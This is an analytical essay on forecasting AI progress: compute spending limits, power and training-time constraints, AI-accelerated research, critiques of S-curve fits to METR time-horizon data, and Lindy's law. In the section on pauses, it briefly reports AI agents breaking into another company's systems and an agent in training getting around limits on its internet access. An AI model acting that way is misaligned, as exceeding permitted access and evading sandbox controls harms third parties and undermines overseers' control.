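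Companies, however, mostly plan to spend more in 2027. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Alphabet, Google's parent, expects its capital spending to "significantly increase". Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, after budgeting $88 billion for all its investment in 2026. Plans are weaker evidence than completed purchases, especially when the money has to come from lenders or shareholders. But the surveyed fund managers were only guessing what companies would do, and 73% of the large US companies that PYMNTS surveyed expected to raise their AI budgets.

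Spending also overstates how much computing the companies get. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's investment budget to higher memory chip prices, according to Tom's Hardware. That money raises spending growth without adding processors.

### Chips, power, data and training time to 2030

If spending growth slows, leading AI developers' compute can keep growing at its old rate for a while if they take a larger share of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples. A 20% share would double in about 2.5 years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world total. For it to keep quadrupling, total AI investment would have to more than double every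 year, even allowing for better chips.

Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop when this happens. Companies that spend a constant amount each year still add to their stock of chips, each generation of chips is better, and researchers can keep training new models on a fixed amount of compute. On its dashboard, Epoch AI describes growth in training compute, training costs and data-centre power as set to continue through 2030, but some of its more detailed findings suggest that parts of this growth will slow sooner.

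Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If the trend continued, the record would reach about 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site, which is due to pass Colossus 2, to have 3.7 million by then. A data centre of this size takes about two years to build, so work on any larger one due to open by January 2028 should already have started. SpaceX's plans might close the gap, and developers can also connect several sites to train one model.

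Electricity limits the same projects. The capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, as Epoch AI supposes, growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year. That is still fast, and newer chips do more computing per watt.

Training runs can't keep getting longer either. They have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI finds economic reasons to think that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If the trend continues, the largest runs will reach nine months around 2027, though this estimate could be off by two years either way. Longer training contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If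 runs stopped lengthening, compute growth would slow from fivefold a year to between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold, unless developers bought more chips to compensate.

Nobody has a comparable calculation for data. Cunningham and colleagues report that some researchers think most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, while others think better algorithms get more out of the same data. If the first group is right, a shortage of good data could slow growth in efficiency. Filtering poor text out of training data is mostly a one-time gain, but developers can keep producing new practice problems for reinforcement learning, and AI systems may help write them.

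### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI abilities. They assumed that a model's time horizon Y depends on its training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, so that Y = F(A · C). Efficiency improves as developers run experiments, which need compute E of their own:

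dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. In the long run, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If the time horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, the growth rate of the time horizon must be proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

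Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that its developer trained in much the same way. On logarithmic scales, the plot of time horizon against compute was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't regard two families as decisive.

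As of 2025, OpenAI projected that its compute would grow more slowly after about 2028. Under these projections, the model predicts that AI systems will first complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80% reliability is longer, at seven years, because that milestone comes later, so more of the growth needed to reach it happens after the slowdown begins.

The model does not explain the period after 2024 well. METR's doubling time fell from 196 days for the whole series to 89 days for recent models, so under the model, compute growth should have more than doubled. Epoch AI's figures for training compute show no such jump, although developers have published little about the compute used for their newest models. A change in training method can apparently move the time horizon away from the model's prediction for at least a couple of years. The model is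 more useful for judging a long slowdown, provided that compute remains the bottleneck in research. It does not account for AI systems that do the research themselves.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

Better AI systems could help researchers find better algorithms, which would produce still better AI systems. This feedback could keep abilities growing even when inputs such as money and chips stop growing. Kurzweil based his computing forecast on a similar loop, but the chip industry still needed more and more researchers.

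Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback must be for AI progress to accelerate with no increase in human researchers or compute. In their model, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1. One is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency from each 1% of extra research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. Another is the 6.5 ECI points that come from multiplying efficiency by e. The last, r, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. The condition is

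1 × 6.5 × r > 1

so each point has to add at least 15% to research effort.

They estimate that each point currently adds about 9% to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). To reach the threshold, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points.

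Both numbers are very uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, and research effort still only triples, the threshold drops to about 7% and the feedback would already be strong enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would mean only 2–4% per point, below even the lower threshold. The feedback is strong enough only on the most favourable estimates, but it seems to be getting stronger.

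The companies' own measurements support that last point. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared research decisions by people and by its models, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and Epoch AI found that its researchers' use of these agents, valued at market prices, was doubling roughly every month.

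Most of these figures measure how much researchers use AI, and a company can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed up software developers, whereas models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. But independent measurement has become harder, because some developers declined to take part in METR's follow-up trial or left out tasks on which they expected AI to help. The trial therefore probably understated the speedup.

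Uneven progress could end the feedback early. If training depends on two kinds of algorithm that use equal amounts of compute, and AI improves only one of them, even a perfect version of that one can at most halve the total compute. Amdahl's law limits parallel computers in the same way. Some components also have little room to improve. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become only twice as fast. In such cases, AI research would speed up for a while and then slow again, even if the feedback had passed the threshold.

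Even if the feedback loop is below the threshold, extra help from AI adds to the growth rate as long as spending and compute keep growing, and it can make up for part of a slowdown in either. Better models also bring in money for chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But if spending and compute stopped growing while the feedback remained below the threshold, progress would gradually slow.

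### Pauses and local opposition

People can also slow a technology on purpose. The US did this by banning supersonic flight over land, and AI developers did it in 2026 by pausing some of their own work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

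Training compute doubles every five months, so a two-week pause, about a tenth of that time, would hardly show on a chart. By the standard applied to the land speed record, a pause breaks the trend only if it lasts about as long as a doubling, which is five months for training compute and 34 years for land speed. A year without larger training runs would leave training compute at a fifth of its trend value.

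Local opposition has so far had a modest effect on construction. In the first three months of 2026, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, about 6% of what the four largest companies spent or planned to spend from 2024 to 2026. Developers can move some of these projects elsewhere, but at this rate of growth a year's delay in finding a new site sets training compute back by more than two doublings.

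## Whether a growth curve shows that its end is near

While growth is still fast, fitting an S-curve to a trend rarely shows where it will level off, because an S-curve far below its ceiling looks almost the same whether the ceiling is a hundred or a thousand times the present value. Limits on money, power and construction give a rough idea of when some AI trends will slow, but estimating those limits takes a lot of information about inputs and is much harder than fitting a curve.

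### How a ceiling slows growth

The formula for the logistic curve is

y = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection point and r is the growth rate at the start. The growth rate at any later moment is r(1 − y/K).

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Doublings left below the ceiling | Time to the inflection point, in starting doubling times |
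|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 80% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |

Noise in the data can easily hide the early part of this slowdown. Suppose a forecaster has two measurements taken one doubling apart, each accurate to about 10%. Their ratio is uncertain by about 14%, and the growth rate calculated from it by about 20% (0.14 ÷ 0.69). The slowdown exceeds this error only after the measure has passed a fifth of its ceiling, when the inflection point is less than two doubling times away. Two doubling times are 68 years for the land speed record, but about six months for the time horizon at its pace since 2024. More measurements reduce the error, but the forecaster also has to estimate the starting rate from the same data.

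*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) tests how well the ceiling of a logistic curve can be estimated, using simulated data for which the true ceiling is known. Estimates based on only the early and middle parts of the curve left an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure the errors in such fits. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling is less than 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives 95% confidence for much the same case.

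An error of 20% would be small enough for most forecasts, but getting it that low takes data covering half of the curve. By then the trend has reached its inflection point, and its percentage growth rate has already fallen to half its starting value. The 20% figure also applies only if the measure follows a logistic curve, and many measures don't. According to *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022), most curves for the spread of innovations are lopsided, usually with a longer upper part. A symmetrical curve fitted to the lower part of such a trend would put the ceiling too low.

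### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

A fitted logistic curve can level off too low even when growth really is logistic. By 2007 Modis had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves to historical data. He warned that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, whatever program the forecaster uses. In his part of *Forecasting* (2020), he repeats the warning and adds that forecasters usually give no error margins for their S-curves.

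To correct for the bias toward low ceilings, Modis makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. He points out that this is within the expected error, which is a fair defence of a single forecast, but the bias would also produce a forecast that is too low.

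*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports that early estimates of the ceiling tend to settle near twice the current value. The true ceiling is often far higher, because an exponentially growing measure takes as long to go from 1% to 2% of its ceiling as from 10% to 20%, and so spends much of its growth period at very small fractions. Twice the current value is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing else, since a measure that is equally likely to be at any fraction of its ceiling has an even chance of being below half. The paper recommends treating any ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound.

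A ceiling at twice the current value also puts the inflection point at the present. An S-curve fitted to a trend that is still growing is therefore likely to place the inflection point around the year of the fit. In 2007, for example, Modis estimated that Microsoft's niche "could well be half full".

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, got a similar result for AI. They fitted a sum of S-curves, which represent successive waves of research, to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They found that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024, and they expect it to decline around 2035–40 without a fundamental innovation. Counts of AI papers gave a similar date for the fastest growth, but those data also ended in 2023, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

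S-curves also did worse than a simpler method in a direct comparison. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) forecast the number of papers in various technical fields using both S-curves and ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its own past values. The two methods had similar errors for most fields, but the S-curve's percentage error rose about a hundredfold for a minority of emerging technologies, the kind whose future is hardest to guess. Counts of papers may behave differently from technical performance.

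### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) is the best-known attempt to find an inflection point in AI progress. It fits a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had reported that the inflection point of its own S-curve was far in the future.

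The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. These figures must be in squared minutes, because the longest horizons in the data were only a few hours. The typical error was therefore about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential.

This comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising squared error in the horizons themselves, while METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes and GPT-5's is 2 hours 17 minutes. A curve that doubles both values is off by 4 minutes for GPT-4 and by 137 minutes for GPT-5. After squaring, the error for GPT-5 counts almost 1,200 times as much as the error for GPT-4, whereas the two count equally when measured in logarithms.

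The S-curve's shape and the scores therefore depend almost entirely on the newest few models, although the older models cover most of the period. An error of 71 minutes on one of the 15 models would account for the exponential's entire score.

Logarithms suit these data better because of how METR estimates a time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula

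chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where h is the model's time horizon, t is the length of the task, β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula contains only the logarithm of the horizon, so errors in the fit tend to change the horizon by a percentage, which is many more minutes for a long horizon than for a short one.

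Ge and colleagues call the comparison of errors "not fair". They also note that they tested each curve on the data they had fitted it to, which favours curves with more adjustable parameters.

### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation of why growth might look exponential and still be about to end. They split a model's time horizon h into two parts:

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

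B is the base model's ability, R is the ability that reasoning training adds, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. R is zero for models without this training. B and R each follow an S-curve over time. On this account, base models began to level off just as reasoning training arrived, and rapid early gains from that training kept overall ability growing.

They fitted this model to METR's task-by-task results. The inflection point fell on 21 November 2024 for base ability, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and on 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The mean squared error was 203.69, lower than that of METR's exponential but much higher than that of the single S-curve. When they made both parts exponential instead, the error rose to 2,874.67.

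They also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which overall ability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. While all the factors are far below their ceilings, the product grows exponentially. Each factor that levels off stops contributing to the product's growth, which ends when the last factor levels off.

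In this simplified version, percentage growth can only slow down, but growth in METR's data sped up around 2024. The fitted model can speed up because reasoning adds a new source of growth partway through. The theorem therefore explains how a slowdown could follow, but the fitted model's acceleration comes from its assumption about when reasoning arrived.

The two-part model is a form of succession, and its forecast depends on whether another successor arrives. Ge and colleagues accept that AI breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but they see no guarantee of more. Modis's approach to S-curves would give more weight to that record. Marketers used to ask him whether a competitor's powerful new product would upset his forecasts. He answered that such products had appeared many times during the period the data covered, so the trend already reflected them. By the same reasoning,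 new training methods are part of the trend that METR measured, and growth should continue as long as they keep arriving at about the same rate.

Ge and colleagues say that continued exponential growth remains plausible and that they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. Their evidence is enough to show this fragility, but not to support the stronger claim in their abstract that the data fail to support exponential growth even over shorter periods, because that claim rests mainly on an S-curve that gives the older models almost no weight.

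### What later models did to the curve

New data tested the S-curve almost immediately. The curve reached half its ceiling at its supposed inflection point, two months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Because the curve was within a few minutes of most of the data, its ceiling could hardly be much above twice GPT-5's horizon, or about 4.6 hours.

On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date, METR added a result for Claude Opus 4.6. In March it corrected a mistake that had inflated recent horizons, which put Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, about 2.6 times the S-curve's approximate ceiling. The next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, exceeded the range METR can measure reliably.

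Ge and colleagues also left out Claude Opus 4.5, whose result METR had published on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. The newest model they included was from November. So few recent models determined the curve that even one more could have moved the inflection point.

These results rule out the single S-curve, or at least its ceiling, but they don't prove that growth is exponential, because an S-curve with a much higher ceiling would still fit. The results also can't show whether reasoning passed an inflection point in June 2026, as the two-part model predicted, because METR's tasks had stopped giving reliable measurements for the best models a month earlier.

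*Position*, Ge and colleagues' later version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, still makes their main claim, that the inflection point has passed. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

One way to test a growth curve is to fit it to part of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI did this for four measures of AI ability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of them, which it attributed to reasoning models. Predicting the remaining data well is better evidence for a curve than closely matching the data it was fitted to. But this method can only test forecasts up to the present, and a curve that predicted the past two years well may still fail in the next one.

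### Four shapes that fit the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the data using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In this case, the AI models are the test-takers and METR's tasks are the questions. The reanalysis compares four possible shapes for the growth in ability over time, including one that levels off at a ceiling.

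All four fitted METR's current data about equally well, as measured by how well they predicted results left out of the fit, but their forecasts were very different. The table shows when each predicts that AI models will complete tasks of two lengths with 50% success, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. The longer task, 125 years of human work, is a threshold that some forecasters link to the automation of programming.

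| Shape of ability over time | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth in time horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
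| Saturating (levels off) | Almost never | Almost never |

The three curve shapes without a ceiling predict dates that differ by only ten months for one-month tasks, but by more than two and a half years for 125-year tasks. The intervals are also too narrow, because the author treated the human completion times as exact. Wider intervals would still leave out the main uncertainty, which is the choice of shape. Someone who gives the saturating curve a 25% chance has to accept about a 25% chance that AI will never reach either task length.

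A METR researcher replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the shapes would probably fit the earlier trend badly. The researcher guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. If so, the data from 2019 to 2023 would leave fewer plausible shapes and would be evidence against a ceiling.

The author then refitted all four shapes to the full data, and their scores were even closer together than before, so the older data did not narrow the choice. None of the smooth curves fit the change of pace around 2024 well, and the older data might be more useful for comparing shapes that allow for a sudden change. A forecaster who thinks that newer training methods changed the trend has good reason to discard the older results, but that leaves only two or three years of data from which to judge the shape.

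METR prefers an exponential to a logistic curve partly because growth in the time horizon has shown no sign of slowing. This argument is weak, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would fit about as well. METR's better argument is that small differences in such data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. This is a good reason not to trust a fitted ceiling, but it is not evidence that the ceiling is far away.

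Disagreements about the level of a trend usually matter less than disagreements about its shape. For tasks that models complete with 80% success, METR estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of about 15 minutes, while the reanalysis puts it at 0.8 minutes. The lower figure is for a randomly chosen task of a given length, and some tasks are much harder than others that take people equally long. A statistician who works with METR used the same definition and got horizons about twice as long as METR's, so the level is still very uncertain. But if ability grows linearly, switching from a task of average difficulty to a randomly chosen one delays the forecast for one-month tasks by only 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

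The shape of a growth curve depends partly on the units. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks which take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

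If models improved steadily in the difficulty of the tasks they could do, their time horizons would rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then more slowly. On a chart, the trend would seem to be starting to level off, even though the models were still improving at the same pace. The best models are now far above that range, but difficulty could also rise unevenly with length among much longer tasks.

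### Endings called too early and too late

The official forecasts of solar power and birth rates mentioned earlier also predicted the end of a trend too early. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares the growth of solar power with successive forecasts from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Year after year, the forecasters expected yearly additions of solar power to level off or even fall slightly, but additions kept growing at about the same rate. Such errors grow quickly. If yearly additions grow by 30% a year and a forecaster expects them to stay flat, actual additions will be 3.7 times the forecast after five years.

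Birth rates mostly kept falling steadily in the countries where the United Nations had expected the decline to slow. The decline may have ended last year in South Korea, but it continues in Colombia and Chile. The UN had good reason to expect a slowdown eventually, since a birth rate cannot fall below zero, but it could not tell from this when the slowdown would begin.

Other forecasters have made the opposite mistake by expecting growth to continue for too long, as Lienhard did with the land speed record. Kurzweil's formula overestimated the growth in computing per dollar between 2015 and 2022 by a factor of about 40, even on GPUs.

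Counting such failures is a poor way to decide which mistake is more common. If a trend lasts 20 years, a forecaster who predicts every year that it will end within the next year is wrong 19 times, while one who predicts every year that it will continue is wrong only once. The second forecaster has a much better record but gives no warning before the trend ends.

A growth curve may not show that its end is near, because growth does not always slow gradually. The airspeed record was still rising at its usual rate in 1965, just before it almost stopped rising.

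## What the age of a trend says about how much longer it will last

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in May 2026 that a trend's age is enough for a default forecast of how much longer it will last, even when its curve doesn't show when it will end. He thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it, but AI forecasters understand only parts of the process behind AI progress. They know what data centres cost, for example, but not how long researchers will keep finding new ways to generate training data. For a process that is a complete mystery, he recommends Lindy's law, under which a trend will on average continue for about as long as it already has.

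Alexander dates AI's present growth to 2019, so his default estimate is that it will last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. He uses these numbers mainly to argue that anyone who claims AI will level off before it reaches some dangerous level should either present a model of the process or explain why they don't start from Lindy's law without one.

### Where the 22% comes from

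Suppose that the present is a random moment in the life of a trend, equally likely to fall anywhere between its start and its end. A trend of age t will last at least another s years if the present falls within the first t ÷ (t + s) of its life, so

chance of an end within s years = s ÷ (t + s)

Under this model, a seven-year-old trend has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within the next two years. The chance reaches 50% when the forecast period equals the trend's age, so the median forecast is that the trend will last seven more years.

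Alexander illustrates the idea with two geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, a visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect another eruption soon, and the formula gives an 86% chance of one within the hour. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, the chance of one within the hour is about one in 880 million.

The words "on average" in Lindy's law could refer to the median or the mean. Under the formula above, the median remaining life is seven years, but the mean is infinite because the chance of lasting another s years, 7 ÷ (7 + s), falls so slowly that extremely long lives raise the mean without limit. If remaining life were capped at 1,000 years, the mean would be 35 years. With a cap of a million years, it would be 83.

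Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that either the mean or the median remaining life can always equal a trend's age, but not both. In each case, the chance that a trend of age t lasts another s years follows a power law, also called a Pareto distribution:

(t ÷ (t + s))^α

An exponent α of 1 gives the median version. To find the exponent for the mean version, let S(t) be the chance that a trend reaches age t. The mean remaining life at that age is the area under S beyond t, divided by S(t). If it always equals a · t, then

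∫ₜ^∞ S(u) du = a · t · S(t)

Differentiating both sides and solving gives S(t) ∝ t^−(1 + 1/a). *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, derives its power law from the same assumption. If the mean remaining life equals the age, a is 1 and S(t) ∝ t^−2. The chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and its median remaining life is 2.9 years.

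Taking "on average" literally therefore gives almost twice Alexander's chance of an early end. Ord finds more natural support for the median version, which gives the 22%. He also mentions a mechanism with an exponent of one half, in which a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random until it falls too low. That mechanism would give a 12% chance of an early end.

### Gott's rule and its critics

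The random-moment argument comes from Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton. Gott recalls in *A grim reckoning* (1997) that he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondered how long it would stand. He had no special knowledge of East–West relations, but he also had no reason to think his visit came at a special time. So there was a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life, in which case it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

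Gott (1993) published the method in *Nature*. Its 95% range for how much longer something will last runs from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age. For a seven-year-old AI trend, that is about two months to 273 years. The 50% range, 2.3 to 21 years, is more useful.

The formula has done well in tests. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports on the 44 plays and musicals that were running in New York on the day Gott's first paper appeared. Forty had closed, all within the formula's 95% range. Gott could also settle the cases of 312 of the 313 world leaders in power that day, and the formula was right for 295 of them.

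These tests are less impressive than they sound. The top of the range is 1,521 times the bottom, and Ord shows that such a rule will be right about as often as it should be for almost any population. If someone forecast every year that a person would live as long again, the forecasts before the midpoint of that life would be too low and those after it would be too high. Half would fall on each side, even though people become more likely to die as they age. Many of the individual forecasts would still be terrible, such as one giving a 60-year-old an even chance of reaching 120.

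The physicist Carlton Caves tried to settle the matter with a bet, which he describes in *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008). He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age. If the rule was right, Gott would gain an average of $3,000 from the six bets. Gott declined, and Caves later confirmed that he would have won all six.

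Gott replied that his rule applies to a random dog, and that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition. Caves agrees that the rule is true of a dog whose age nobody has looked at, but in that case it predicts nothing about how long the dog will live. Once a forecaster knows the age, the right estimate is

chance of lasting another s years = Π(t + s) ÷ Π(t)

where Π(x) is the chance that something of this kind lasts longer than x. The forecaster has to get Π from whatever they know about dogs, plays or trends. The result matches Gott's rule only if they can identify no typical time scale at all.

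Gott's example of Bill Clinton shows how much such knowledge can add. Clinton had been president for 127 days when the first paper appeared, so the formula gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days. Gott used the terms of earlier presidents to narrow this to 72 to 4,295 days. When he added the two-term limit, the chance of re-election and the risks of death or resignation, the range became 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper appeared. Gott concludes that actuarial data, where they exist, may give better estimates than his formula, and he and Caves disagree less on this point than the refused bet suggests.

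How much longer we should expect an AI trend to continue depends largely on whether anyone knows how long growth periods typically last. AI Impacts' average of 20 years is weak evidence of a typical length. Someone who trusts that figure even roughly is not completely ignorant of the time scale, and so should expect something different from Lindy's law.

### What different hazard rates imply

The hazard rate is the chance that a growth period ends in the next year, given that it has lasted until now. In *The Lindy effect*, Cook (2012) says that the hazard rate rises with age for people, stays constant for radioactive atoms, and falls with age for anything that follows a Pareto distribution. He includes technologies in the last group.

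Under the median version of Lindy's law, the hazard is 1/t, or about 14% a year for a seven-year-old trend and 7% for one twice as old. With a constant hazard of 5% a year, a trend of any age lasts 20 more years on average. The table below also uses a simple rising hazard, which is proportional to the trend's age and set so that a new growth period lasts 20 years on average. That hazard is 2.7% a year at age seven and 7.9% at age 20.

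The start dates are 2010, when the longer record of training compute growth begins; 2019; and 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Each cell gives the chance that growth ends in the two years after late 2026, followed by the median number of years left.

| Assumption | Start in 2010 (age 16) | Start in 2019 (age 7) | Start in 2024 (age 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median remaining life equals age | 11%; 16 years | 22%; 7 years | 50%; 2 years |
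| Mean remaining life equals age | 21%; 6.6 years | 40%; 2.9 years | 75%; 0.8 years |
| Constant hazard, mean of 20 years | 10%; 14 years | 10%; 14 years | 10%; 14 years |
| Rising hazard, mean of 20 years | 12%; 9 years | 6%; 13 years | 2%; 17 years |

For a trend that began in 2019, the chance that it ends within two years ranges from 6% to 40%, depending on which law is assumed. That chance is lower for older trends under Lindy's law, higher for older trends under a rising hazard, and the same at any age under a constant hazard.

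Cook's view that technologies follow Lindy's law doesn't settle which row to use, because a technology can survive long after it stops improving quickly. Power stations still run on steam more than 170 years after the growth period that Lienhard found for steam engines.

Ord shows that Lindy's law can hold even if a trend never becomes any sturdier. He uses an example from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in which someone draws balls from an urn, puts each one back, and has no idea what share of them are black. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1 ÷ (n + 2). If each year of growth counts as a white ball, a seven-year-old trend has an 11% chance of ending in the next year and a 20% chance of ending within two. The estimated chance of a black ball falls with each white one because the observer has more evidence that black balls are rare, even though the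 contents of the urn never change.

The same thing happens with a constant but unknown hazard. If every rate from zero to K is equally likely, the chance that a trend reaches age t is

(1 − e^(−Kt)) ÷ (K · t)

A forecaster who thinks the yearly hazard could be anything from zero to 50% should give a seven-year-old trend a 21% chance of ending within two years, close to Alexander's 22%. One who is sure the hazard is at most 10% should say 8%. Alexander's figure therefore makes sense for someone who would not have been surprised if AI progress had stopped after two or three years. People who already expected technological trends to last for decades learn much less from seven years of survival.

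### Trends that use up their headroom

Lindy's law seems a poor fit for growth towards a fixed ceiling, because every doubling leaves fewer doublings to go. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) gives an extreme example. A prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and sees that 20 minutes have passed. Gott's rule gives a two-thirds chance of at least ten more minutes, although the timer leaves exactly ten.

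Spending on data centres comes closest to this case. At its present growth rate, the largest companies' capital spending would equal world output in less than ten years. Gott's rule gives this three-year-old trend a 24% chance of lasting past that point. A forecaster who knows about this limit should put the chance near zero. Alexander would presumably agree, since he recommends the rule only for processes that nobody understands.

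Defenders of Lindy's law have a better answer when nobody knows where the ceiling is. Ord considers a hazard that grows as some power β of age, and again assumes that its unknown scale is equally likely to take any value up to some maximum. In the long run, the chance of surviving to a given age then follows a power law with exponent β + 1. If the hazard is proportional to age, the exponent is 2, which gives the 40% calculated earlier. Under these assumptions, a trend that becomes more likely to end as it ages still has a longer expected future the older it gets, but a shorter one than Alexander's version implies.

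A hazard proportional to age gives 40% here but only 6% in the table, mostly because the two figures assume different amounts of knowledge about how long growth periods typically last. The table assumes they are known to last 20 years on average, which makes a seven-year-old trend young. A forecaster who doesn't know the average also has to consider that such trends might typically last eight years, in which case seven years is old.

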